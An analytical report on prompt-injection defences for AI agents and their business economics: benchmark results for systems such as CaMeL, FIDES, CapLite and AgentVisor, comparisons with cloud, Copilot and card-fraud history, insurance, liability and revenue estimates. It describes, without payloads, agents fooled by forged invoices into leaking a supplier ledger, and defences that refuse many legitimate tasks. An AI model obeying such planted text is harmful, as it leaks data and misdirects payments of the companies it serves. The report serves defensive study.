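PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on posts on simulated websites. It blocked every attack, needed no approvals, and with every model completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. The undefended agent often did worse because the planted text confused it. The researchers had labelled posts as untrusted but the site's own buttons and menus as trusted. Similar labels might let an agent follow a shop's request for a code while ignoring the same request in a customer review. They would not help with a supplier's email, because an outsider wrote all of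 it.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses ordinary code instead of a model to derive its security rules from the tool descriptions. The model must commit to every change it will make before it reads any outside data, and each recipient, amount and destination must appear in the user's request or receive the user's approval. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But when not under attack, it completed only 28.1 percent of tasks, against 59.4 percent for the undefended agent. If the manufacturer's clerk had to type in every amount and supplier, she would be doing much of the invoice agent's work herself.

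*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of utility. In its system, a second model reviews each tool call without seeing the raw outside text and sends the agent a correction if something looks wrong. The average attack success rate was 0.65 percent, and utility fell by 1.45 percent. However, the researchers tested only handwritten attacks, and the reviewing model can make mistakes, so this result doesn't yet show that the gap has closed.

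*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, predicts that its utility will improve as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks like AgentDojo's, where weak models failed because their programs did not run. Better models would not help much on AgentDyn, where even a perfect program written in advance lacks information that only appears later. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks a program for policy violations before running it and asks the planning model to repair it. This avoids wasted work but has the same limitation, because the repair happens before the agent has read anything.

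Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including filters and systems that control actions, on tasks where the agent must use what it reads. None was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Some of the systems that control actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

### Commercial use and suitable tasks

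The strongest published results for these defences come from benchmarks, not from companies' daily work. Microsoft has released FIDES's code with a tutorial. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular kits for building agents, and ran benchmark tasks through them. This shows that a developer could add Progent to an existing product without rebuilding the agent, but not that companies have done so.

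Simpler versions of the same idea are already in use. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had made their agents read-only, and one had put its own software between the agent and the company's live systems. Like AgentVisor, Claude Code's auto mode has a reviewer that doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read.

Where a company should use the stricter systems depends mainly on whether it can set out the steps before the agent reads outside text, and whether recipients and amounts come from records that outsiders can't change. The table applies both questions to six tasks. The answers are judgements about how companies usually organise the work.

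| Task | Can the company fix the steps in advance? | Where do the important details come from? | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a weekly sales summary to managers | Yes | Company records | Little |
| Match invoices to orders and query errors | Yes | Ledger addresses and order prices | Release payments and judge bills with no agreed price |
| Tell customers where their orders are | Mostly | Login records and the order system | Answer unusual questions |
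| Change a supplier's bank details on request | Yes | The supplier's message | Confirm every change with the supplier |
| Book travel on outside websites | Rarely | Websites | Approve unexpected steps and the final price |
| Deal with whatever arrives in a shared inbox | No | Messages from anyone | Approve most important actions |

The first three tasks suit CaMeL or FIDES today, if someone writes and maintains the policies. Weekly summaries gain the least from them, since the agent needs no outside text. Changing bank details is a poor fit even though the steps never vary, because the new account number has to come from the supplier's message. Travel booking and shared inboxes are difficult because the company can't list every step that a website or customer might require, even though it could, for example, restrict payments to approved hotels.

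These defences suit most of the invoice agent's work. In the earlier illustration, the risk of a leaked ledger outweighed the savings from letting an agent with a 1 percent attack success rate write to suppliers. If the agent could read only the relevant supplier's entry and write only to the address in the ledger, a forged invoice could no longer cause it to leak the whole ledger. The company could then let it write to suppliers even if the model remained easy to fool, as long as the policies and extra computing cost less than the clerks' time saved.

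## What has persuaded companies to lift security limits before

Policies of this kind help the manufacturer only if its finance director trusts them enough to let the agent write to suppliers. The fifth premise is that companies lift their limits once they have a defence they believe in. Four earlier cases give some evidence on this. Companies hesitated to put data in the cloud, banned chatbots in 2023 and delayed Microsoft 365 Copilot, while payment cards spread despite fraud that nobody has stopped. Use grew in all four cases, but better security was seldom the only change.

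### Cloud computing

A company that moves to the cloud keeps its data on a provider's computers, often alongside other customers' data. In 2009 the research firm IDC asked IT managers to rate the drawbacks of the cloud from one to five, and 87.5 percent gave security at least a three, up from 74.6 percent in 2008. Many companies kept their most sensitive systems in their own data centres.

Cloud providers hired outside auditors to check their controls against published standards. From 2011, the US government also approved cloud services for federal agencies through a programme called FedRAMP. Providers are responsible for protecting the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers separate, while customers decide who may open which files.

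Companies kept naming security as a problem. Flexera, which sells software for controlling cloud costs, reported in 2023 that spending had overtaken security as the most common cloud challenge for the first time in more than a decade, with 82 percent naming spending and 79 percent naming security. Yet the annual revenue of AWS, the largest provider, grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $107.6 billion in 2024. Microsoft (2026) told investors that revenue from Azure, a rival to AWS, passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026.

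Even a serious breach did not reverse the move to the cloud. In 2019 a hacker exploited a badly configured firewall and took data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. Under the division of duties with AWS, Capital One was responsible for the firewall, and the bank's regulator fined it $80 million. Capital One still closed its last data centre in 2020.

Managers evidently called security a challenge every year while still moving more systems to the cloud. Those who now name it as a barrier to AI agents may likewise expand their use of agents. Security fears may still have slowed the cloud market's growth, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

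### The chatbot bans of 2023

In the spring of 2023 Samsung found that its engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and it barred staff from using such tools on company devices. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and other banks had restricted ChatGPT a few months earlier. Samsung feared that the text would stay on another company's servers, where it could not easily be deleted, and might reach other users. At the time, OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into the consumer version of ChatGPT.

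In March 2023, OpenAI changed its terms so that it would no longer train by default on data that companies sent through its API. In August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise with the same promise, and other developers offered similar terms.

Companies soon relaxed the bans. By the summer of 2024, JPMorgan was giving tens of thousands of employees an assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported more than a million paying business users in September 2024 and more than seven million business seats in November 2025. Samsung's IT services company agreed in 2025 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise. Wells Fargo has since bought at least 60,000 seats of Copilot, according to Microsoft.

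The new terms probably helped because they addressed the fear that companies had expressed. Better models and pressure from employees already using chatbots must have helped too. OpenAI could also easily make the promise because it controls what it trains on, but it does not control what a criminal writes in an invoice, so no contract can guarantee that the agent will never read a hostile one.

### Copilot and old file permissions

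Microsoft 365 Copilot raised a different worry because it can leak data without an attacker, whereas EchoLeak made it possible for an attacker to steal data. Copilot answers from anything the user has permission to open, and in many companies employees can open far more than anyone intended. Employees share folders with the whole company for one project and never withdraw the access. A salary spreadsheet in such a folder may go unnoticed for ten years because nobody knows where to look, until someone asks Copilot what the managers earn.

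Companies knew about the risks of oversharing and data loss before most of them had tried Copilot. In Gartner's 2023 survey on Microsoft 365, almost 60 percent of respondents counted oversharing, data loss and the uncontrolled spread of files among the biggest risks. Gartner (2024) reported this in advice to companies' chief lawyers, who increasingly had to approve Copilot.

Most companies responded with small trials. Goss, Cain and Roth (2024) found in *Copilot for Microsoft 365* that 60 percent of the organisations Gartner surveyed were running pilots and only 6 percent had finished one and were moving to a large roll-out. A year later, Moore (2025) reported in *Gartner* that 40 percent of 187 IT leaders were running pilots and another 19 percent were planning them. Of those that had finished pilots, 5 percent were moving to a larger deployment that year. Dan Wilson, a Gartner analyst,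 said most organisations were "waiting it out".

Wilson also said that reducing the risks took much more effort than most companies had planned for. Some limited Copilot to trusted employees in low-risk jobs, and many relied on training. Those that tried to clean up their files often had to buy Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences, its Purview tools for finding exposed data, or products from other vendors. Cain, Goss and Roth (2024) had found in *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* that companies with better-managed information got more value from Copilot, so the clean-up may have improved answers as well as security.

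Companies also had reasons other than security for the delay. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of respondents reported that employees struggled to fit Copilot into their daily routines, and 57 percent that engagement soon declined. Among early British adopters, only 16 percent were impressed and 36 percent were disappointed, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot*. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* describes an Australian bank that bought a few hundred licences to test its data, its costs and its employees' interest in one trial. A company like that might have stayed in its pilot even if its files had been perfectly organised.

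### Paid seats since January 2026

Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that Microsoft disclosed no sales figures for Copilot in October 2025. Microsoft began disclosing them three months later. The table compares its totals with about 450 million commercial users of Microsoft 365.

| Announced | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | More than 20 million | 4.4% |
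| July 2026 | More than 30 million | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | No total given | |

TechRadar's *Despite spending billions, only 3.3% of users pay for Microsoft Copilot* reported that the January total was 160 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies fewer than six million seats at the start of 2025. The Decoder reported the April figure. In October chief executive Satya Nadella said that daily users had risen by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* noted that he did not say how many there were.

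At the list price of $30 a month for large companies, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year and 30 million would bring in $10.8 billion. Actual revenue is lower, since smaller businesses pay about $21 and some large ones probably get discounts.

The number of paid seats also overstates use. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adoption is under 4.5% after 3 years* (Windows Latest, 2026) cites an industry report that found only 20 to 30 percent of paying users opened Copilot in a given week. Microsoft said three weeks later that average weekly engagement matched that of Outlook and Teams, but did not explain how it measured engagement. Wilson had complained in 2025 that Microsoft's default report counted one use in 28 days as adoption.

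Two surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on how many companies held back from using Microsoft Copilot, but they could both be accurate. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* reports that 66 percent of organisations had delayed or cancelled a deployment for fear of exposing confidential files. In a survey by ShareGate, 93 percent had deployed Copilot fully or partly, according to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. Both CoreView and ShareGate sell tools for managing Microsoft 365. If the surveys covered the same organisations, at least 59 percent would have delayed or cancelled a deployment and also deployed Copilot at least partly. For most companies, the fear would then have postponed or narrowed the purchase without preventing it.

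*Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a CoreView survey of 279 decision-makers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* reports that three-quarters of the top executives had ordered a delay to Copilot, compared with 60 percent of managers. Among organisations that had delayed, 48 percent were highly concerned about file links that anyone can open without logging in, compared with 14 percent of those that had deployed. Cleaning up the links may have allowed some companies to deploy. But companies that never worried about their links would also have deployed sooner, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

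### Why companies bought more seats

Better-protected files can explain only part of the growth in 2026. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft then paid to add Anthropic's models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information. Microsoft says that user satisfaction doubled over the three quarters to June 2026. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved users an average of 43 minutes a day.

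Microsoft also began selling the controls and the assistant together. Its E7 suite combines Copilot with the E5 security tools, the login system Entra and Agent 365, which keeps a register of a company's agents. Hundreds of large customers bought millions of seats within two months of its launch, and thousands had bought it by October. These sales are the best commercial sign that buyers will pay for control over AI, although some customers may have chosen the suite to get a discount on products they would have bought anyway.

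Companies kept buying Copilot while prompt injection remained unsolved. Researchers reported new attacks on it in January and June 2026, and the number of paid seats doubled between January and July. Buyers may have accepted the risk because Copilot mostly searches, summarises and drafts, so the growth is weak evidence about whether they would let it pay suppliers.

Microsoft is now asking companies to give agents more authority. In the quarter to June 2026 it introduced Autopilots, agents that work on their own for long periods, including one that runs on OpenClaw, the software that several companies had banned from work computers in February. In October Nadella said Microsoft's approach to security was to "separate intelligence from authority", meaning that it enforces permissions and containment outside the model. The number of Copilot customers using credits, which pay for work beyond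 the subscription, grew by more than 75 percent in the following quarter. Microsoft did not report how many of these customers let an agent act without approval.

### Payment cards

In the late 1960s, American banks mailed millions of credit cards to people who had not asked for them, and some of those people were billed for purchases made by thieves. In 1970, Congress banned the practice and capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Card networks later waived even the $50 for most customers.

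Revolving credit, which consists mostly of credit-card debt, grew from about $5 billion at the end of 1970 to about $55 billion at the end of 1980, according to the Federal Reserve. Prices roughly doubled over the decade, so the real increase was about fivefold. The cap can't explain all of this growth, because card use was already growing before the law, more shops joined the networks, and electronic approval made payment faster. There is also little evidence that fear of theft had kept many people from using a card. The case shows that a payment system can grow very large with a permanent rate of fraud, but it doesn't show that the cap caused the growth.

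Card fraud still cost $33.8 billion worldwide in 2023, or about 6.5 cents for every $100 spent, according to the Nilson Report, a trade publication. Cardholders rarely pay for it directly, since banks and shops cover the losses and recover the money through fees and prices.

The rules also give whoever can reduce fraud a reason to do so. From October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit purchases that a chip would have prevented. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by more than three-quarters at shops that had installed the readers. Criminals moved towards online purchases, where a chip doesn't help, much as an adaptive attacker looks for a way around a defence.

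Companies have weaker protection against bank fraud than consumers do. American law generally leaves a company with the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank acted in good faith and followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure they had agreed on. In 2009 thieves transferred about $589,000 from the account of Patco Construction, a Maine company. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the bank's procedure had not met the standard, partly because nobody acted when the bank's software flagged the transfers as risky. Courts have had decades to work out what counts as reasonable security for a bank, but AI agents are too new for that.

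British rules come closer to the case of a fooled agent, because they cover people whom criminals trick into making payments themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most such victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The smallest businesses qualify, but a manufacturer with several hundred suppliers would not.

### Which case resembles prompt injection

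| Case | What companies or customers feared | What changed | Did the danger go away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Outsiders reaching data on a provider's machines | Audits, standards and a division of duties | No, but customers could check many of the controls |
| Chatbot bans | The vendor keeping or training on company data | Contract terms for businesses | Mostly, for customers with those terms |
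| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employees finding files they should not see | File clean-up, more controls and a better product | Only where companies cleaned up and kept checking |
| Payment cards | Thieves spending the customer's money | A legal cap, monitoring and rules on who pays | No |

A single company could remedy the chatbot and Copilot fears, since OpenAI could change its terms and an administrator can withdraw access to a folder. Companies fear the forged invoice because a determined outsider keeps inventing new ones. Card fraud is the closest match to this threat because both involve an attacker who adapts, a failure rate that defenders can lower but probably not bring to zero, and many harmless transactions that a strict filter would block.

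The comparison with card payments is weak in other ways too. A bank knows how much it can lose on a payment and can often take the money back from the shop, whereas the loss from a stolen ledger has no fixed amount and the ledger can't be made secret again. Card networks also see every transaction and can refuse one that looks odd, but an agent's harmful step may look like an ordinary email. Banks charge for each payment, which gives them income to set against fraud. An agent vendor that charges for computing earns no more for changing bank account details than for summarising a memo, if both take the same amount of computing.

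If the comparison with payment cards holds, companies would need a known and tolerable loss rate and an agreement about who bears the losses, rather than proof that injection is impossible. Experience with cloud computing suggests they would also need a security check by someone other than the seller.

### What a buyer can check

Companies are poor judges of their own protection. In ShareGate's survey, 93 percent of IT leaders said their rules and controls were ready to support AI responsibly, yet nearly one in three organisations had suffered a data exposure through AI in Microsoft 365. If the figures describe the same organisations, at least a fifth had both confidence and an incident, though some may have improved their controls afterwards. In results reported by IT Brief New Zealand, nearly half of respondents were very likely to bring in outsiders to assess their AI governance before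 expanding further.

Some defences are easier for an outsider to check than others. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the invoice agent has no tool for changing bank details, or that it can email only addresses in the ledger. This stays true when the vendor replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the settings. A claim that the model resists 99.9 percent of attacks is much harder to verify. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence), so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failed attacks. In the earlier illustration, the manufacturer could let its agent change bank details only if the rate was below 0.02 percent, and showing that would take about 15,000 failed attacks for each new model.

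Certification is an attempt to do this testing once for many buyers. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published in 2025, covers security, data and privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent and repeat the tests while the certificate is valid. Ordinary security audits of software companies mainly check whether the company follows its procedures, so a vendor could pass one even if its agent is easy to fool.

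AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents lead to fewer losses. The company behind it also arranges insurance for agents. It has a reason to test strictly if it pays part of the claims, and a reason to be lenient if it earns more with each certificate. A certificate covers the vendor's product, not the permissions each customer grants, so an agent could pass every test and still be dangerous at the manufacturer if someone there had connected it to the whole ledger.

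Gartner predicted in March 2026 that by 2028 more than half of large companies would use AI security platforms, which address risks including prompt injection. It also expected a third of IT work through 2030 to go into fixing poorly organised and badly secured data so that companies can use AI safely. If that is right, companies would still have to do much of the work that delayed Copilot, even with a trusted test for prompt injection.

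### Insurers' exclusions and new cover

Insurers could protect companies from some losses, as the card rules protect consumers, but some are excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

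These exclusions would not determine whether insurance covers a loss from a forged invoice, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and claims such as defamation. Any coverage for a stolen ledger would come from a cyber policy, and any coverage for a diverted payment from a crime policy. Manufacturers have had to fight for that coverage even when the fraud deceived a person. American Tooling Center, a Michigan company, sent about $834,000 to an impostor who emailed it posing as a Chinese supplier. Its insurer refused the claim, but in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the policy covered the loss. A policy written to cover the deception of employees may not address losses caused by a deceived AI agent.

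Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's market for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to AIUC-1.

Insurance can help with a permission that saves money on average but could cause a large loss. It can't justify a permission that loses money on average, because the premium has to cover the expected loss. The agent that writes to suppliers, for example, saves the manufacturer $20,000 a year but has about a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $100,000 leak, an expected loss of $10,000. If a policy pays everything above the first $10,000 of a loss, the expected claims are $9,000 a year, and an insurer that adds 40 percent for its costs and profit would charge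 $12,600. After the premium and about $1,000 a year in uninsured losses, the manufacturer comes out $6,400 ahead on average. Without insurance it would gain $10,000 on average, so it gives up $3,600 a year to avoid the large loss. A small company might grant the permission only with insurance.

If attacks were independent, an insurer with 1,000 such customers would pay about 100 claims a year, or $9 million, and seldom more than 130. But if the customers' agents run on the same model, the same malicious text might work on all of them. In the extreme case the insurer would pay nothing for nine years and $90 million in the tenth. The average is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay in the bad year and will charge for that. Card fraud rarely strikes every customer at once, which is one reason banks can absorb it so easily.

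### Who pays when an agent is fooled

Agent vendors already accept some risks for their customers. In 2023 or soon after, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered to defend business customers against claims that an AI's output infringed copyright. The usual contracts do not offer the same protection when an agent follows an outsider's instructions. They commonly cap the vendor's other liabilities at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the manufacturer paid $12,000 for its invoice agent and lost $100,000 through it, it could recover at most about $12,000, and only if it could show that the vendor was at fault.

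Fault would be hard to establish. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among several parties. Developers should train models to resist injection and protect their memory and tools. Companies that deploy agents should isolate them, limit their access, monitor them and keep logs. Tool suppliers and the websites that agents visit also have duties, and users affect the damage by how much access they grant. This division doesn't settle who should pay. In the theft of the ledger, the model obeyed the attacker, the manufacturer had given it access to every supplier's details, and the ledger software released them all at one request, so each party could reasonably blame another.

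A customer harmed by an agent can usually sue the company that used it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about a refund, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A supplier whose bank details leaked through a manufacturer's agent would probably complain to the manufacturer. The company using the agent therefore bears the loss first and has to recover it from the developer under a contract the developer wrote.

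A vendor that promised to compensate customers for successful injections would change this. The promise would also give buyers evidence that a test score can't, because a vendor with a weak defence could not afford to make it. Card issuers are in a similar position, since the cap on cardholders' liability leaves them paying for the fraud they fail to catch. But customers who knew that the vendor would pay might grant their agents too much access. The vendor could refuse to pay unless they limited the agent to one supplier's record at a time and to addresses already in the ledger. Similarly, a shop without a chip reader pays for fraud with counterfeit cards.

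## How much revenue a credible defence could add

A vendor deciding whether to compensate customers for successful injections would want to know how much extra business the promise would bring. That depends on whether withheld permissions cost agent sellers revenue, as the third premise holds, and on how much more companies would spend once they trusted a defence. Nobody has measured either directly, but revenue figures, a large survey and some arithmetic narrow the range of plausible answers.

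### What the sellers earn now

The table gives the latest figures for four large sellers. None of the figures measures company agents alone.

| Seller | Latest figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion run rate, end of October 2026 | All Claude products | Its stock-market filing, based on internal data that no outsider has verified |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion run rate, end of November 2026 | Subscriptions and usage, including consumers' | Unnamed people, though its finance chief gave a similar figure for September |
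| Microsoft | About $10.8 billion a year at list price | More than 30 million Copilot seats, used mostly for searching and drafting | Microsoft's seat count multiplied by the price, before discounts |
| Salesforce | About $3.9 billion a year in recurring revenue | Agentforce and Data 360, a data product | An earlier company figure |

Anthropic calculates its run rate by annualising 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes, and warns that actual revenue may differ materially. Its revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The October run rate is about a fifth higher than that, which is plausible for a company growing this quickly.

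OpenAI's figure is less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's run rate had barely moved in two months and was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. Finance chief Sarah Friar has said on the record only that OpenAI ended September close to $50 billion. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate their run rates in the same way.

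Salesforce (2026) expects total revenue of about $46 billion this fiscal year, so Agentforce and Data 360 together bring in about 8 percent of it. In August the company said that Agentforce's annualised revenue had risen 240 percent (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). Noma's researchers had demonstrated ForcedLeak on Agentforce a year earlier. The leak evidently didn't stop the growth, though nobody knows how much faster Agentforce would have grown without it.

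Adding the four figures together would count some money twice, because Microsoft pays Anthropic for models that it offers inside Copilot.

### When a withheld permission costs the seller money

Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Salesforce charges for some AI services through Flex Credits, and customers used nearly 150 percent more of them last quarter than the quarter before, as MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports. Microsoft still sells Copilot mainly by the seat. The third premise therefore fits Anthropic best and Microsoft worst.

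Even a vendor that charges for usage may lose little when a customer withholds a permission. If the manufacturer's agent drafts emails to suppliers and a clerk sends them, the model has already read the invoice, looked up the supplier and written the text. Permission to send would add only one tool call, so the vendor earns almost the same either way, while the manufacturer pays for the clerk's time.

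The vendor loses much more when human checking limits the number of tasks an agent does. Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 customer queries a day and its staff can check 400 drafted replies. If the agent drafts only those 400, the vendor earns nothing on the other 600. It also earns nothing from a company that decides an agent isn't worth having unless it can work alone. An estimate of lost revenue should count the tasks that agents never start and leave out most of those that a person finishes.

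### Which companies are expanding

McKinsey's latest global survey of AI use ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and had 1,719 respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that among companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller companies, it stayed at about 22 percent. The 2026 figures are based on 595 respondents from large companies and 1,035 from smaller ones, so the 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

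Most of the rise seems to come from large companies that had already been trying agents out. The share of large companies that were only experimenting fell from 25 to 16 percent, while the share using no agents fell only from 30 to 27 percent. These companies expanded their use even though prompt injection remained unsolved. Smaller companies could buy the same models with the same weaknesses, so the weaknesses alone can't explain why only large companies did. Large companies have more security staff to restrict and monitor agents, which may have made the risk more acceptable to them.

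One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their company's use of AI, ranging from 12 percent in consumer goods and retail to 25 percent in technology. About one in ten said that these costs had limited its use of agents in particular. Uber spent its AI budget for the year in four months, and Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains and* (2026). A defence against injection would not lower either company's bill, and some defences, such as CaMeL, would raise it by using more tokens. A vendor that charges by the token would then earn more from each task, but more of its customers would reach their budget limits.

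Only 37 percent of respondents said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. This weakens the fifth premise, since a company that sees no profit from the agents it has may not want more of them, however safe they are. But the question covered AI of every kind, and a gain in one department may be too small to show in the company's accounts. Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, and 60 percent expected their company to spend more on it over the next year.

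### The estimate as a product

Five quantities determine how much revenue a credible defence would add:

- V is the revenue that sellers would earn from the tasks companies now withhold from agents.
- s is the share of V that companies withhold for security reasons.
- m is the share of those tasks for which the security reason is manipulation or data leakage, and not the agent's own mistakes or the vendor's handling of data.
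- d is the share of the remaining tasks that a defence would release.
- u is the share of the released tasks that nothing else then blocks, such as cost, missing skills or a legal duty to have a person decide.

Added revenue = V × s × m × d × u

Each share applies only to what remains after the previous step. The table shows two cases, with current revenue from company agents set at 100 and V at 80. The figures are invented to show how the estimate works.

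| Step | Cautious case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of withheld tasks | 80 | 80 |
| Withheld for security reasons | × 0.5 = 40 | × 0.8 = 64 |
| Because of manipulation or leakage | × 0.4 = 16 | × 0.7 = 44.8 |
| Released by a defence | × 0.6 = 9.6 | × 0.8 = 35.8 |
| Blocked by nothing else | × 0.5 = 4.8 | × 0.8 = 28.7 |

The gain is about 5 in the cautious case and about 29 in the optimistic one. In the optimistic case every share is at least 0.7, but the defence releases little more than a third of the withheld tasks. For a defence to release most of them, all four shares would have to be close to 1.

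The true shares are probably closer to the cautious case. For s, nearly two-thirds of respondents in McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk. That figure falls between the two cases, but it measures the share of companies, not the value of tasks. For m, only two of Gartner's five objections to AI browsers involved outsiders, and American banks tightened their limits after July because of agents that nobody had manipulated.

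Even the cautious value of d may be too high for today's defences. FIDES completed about half of AgentDojo's tasks without approval, and CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. A defence against outsiders also would not stop leaks between colleagues, which m includes.

The optimistic value of u, 0.8, is roughly the share of tasks that would remain if cost were the only other obstacle and blocked a fifth of them. But there are other obstacles, as only 16 percent of respondents in Deloitte's survey said their business processes were ready for agents. If u were 0.16, the gain in the cautious case would fall from 4.8 to 1.5.

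The shares may also depend on one another. A bank is likely to stop an agent from making payments for fear of fraud, and its regulators are also likely to want a person to approve payments. If the companies most afraid of attackers also face the most other obstacles, u is lower for the tasks that a defence releases than for tasks in general.

### How large the withheld market is

V is the least certain of the five quantities, and one could reasonably argue that 80 is far too low. Most fields still use agents far less than programmers do. If accounting, customer service and legal work caught up, the withheld tasks could be worth several times present revenue. With V at 300 and the same shares, the gain would be 18 in the cautious case and about 108 in the optimistic case, enough to double the market.

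But the shares would probably fall as V grew. Companies have no agent for most of the tasks that make V large, and companies without AI mostly give reasons other than security for not using it. Raising V to 300 while keeping s at 0.8 would therefore overstate the gain.

A gain for one seller may be a loss for another. Nearly a third of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their company had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. If safer agents led more companies to build their own software, Anthropic might earn more while sellers of ordinary business software, such as Salesforce, earned less.

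### What the gain is worth in time

Revenue from AI is growing so quickly that even a large one-off gain may equal only a short period of ordinary growth. If revenue triples every year, it reaches 100 × 3ᵗ after t years. A gain that raises revenue by a fraction g is therefore worth

t = ln(1 + g) / ln 3

years of growth. For the cautious case, ln(1.048) / ln 3 is 0.043 years, or about 16 days. For the optimistic case, ln(1.287) / ln 3 is 0.23 years, or just under three months. With V at 300, the gains would be worth about two months and eight months.

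OpenAI's run rate has roughly tripled each year recently. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports that it rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion in 2025. It then reached about $50 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Anthropic grew much faster. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) reports that its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April. The $81 billion in October was therefore a ninefold rise in ten months.

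Tripling is a less reliable guide to the next few years. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter. That was slower than before, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. The same article gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Reaching that target from the October run rate would require growth of only about 70 percent a year.

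| Yearly growth in revenue | Cautious gain (4.8) is worth | Optimistic gain (28.7) is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 16 days | 2.8 months |
| Doubles | 25 days | 4.4 months |
| Rises 70 percent | 32 days | 5.7 months |
| Rises 25 percent | 2.5 months | 13.6 months |

A seller whose growth is slowing would therefore take longer to gain the same extra revenue without a defence. OpenAI, whose run rate hardly changed in October and November, would have more reason to want an extra 5 percent in revenue than Anthropic had in the spring.

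Other factors move revenue by as much as a credible defence would in the optimistic case. OpenAI's outlook implied a run rate of roughly $60 billion, so the reported shortfall was more than 20 percent of what it earned. The people who described the shortfall blamed it largely on a lacklustre new model, GPT-6.2. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives similar reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models, which a defence against forged invoices would not address.

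### A one-off gain or faster growth

The conversion to time assumes that security fears reduce the level of revenue without changing how fast it grows. Removing them would then raise revenue once, and growth would continue at the same rate. If the fears instead slow growth every year, the gain from removing them would increase each year.

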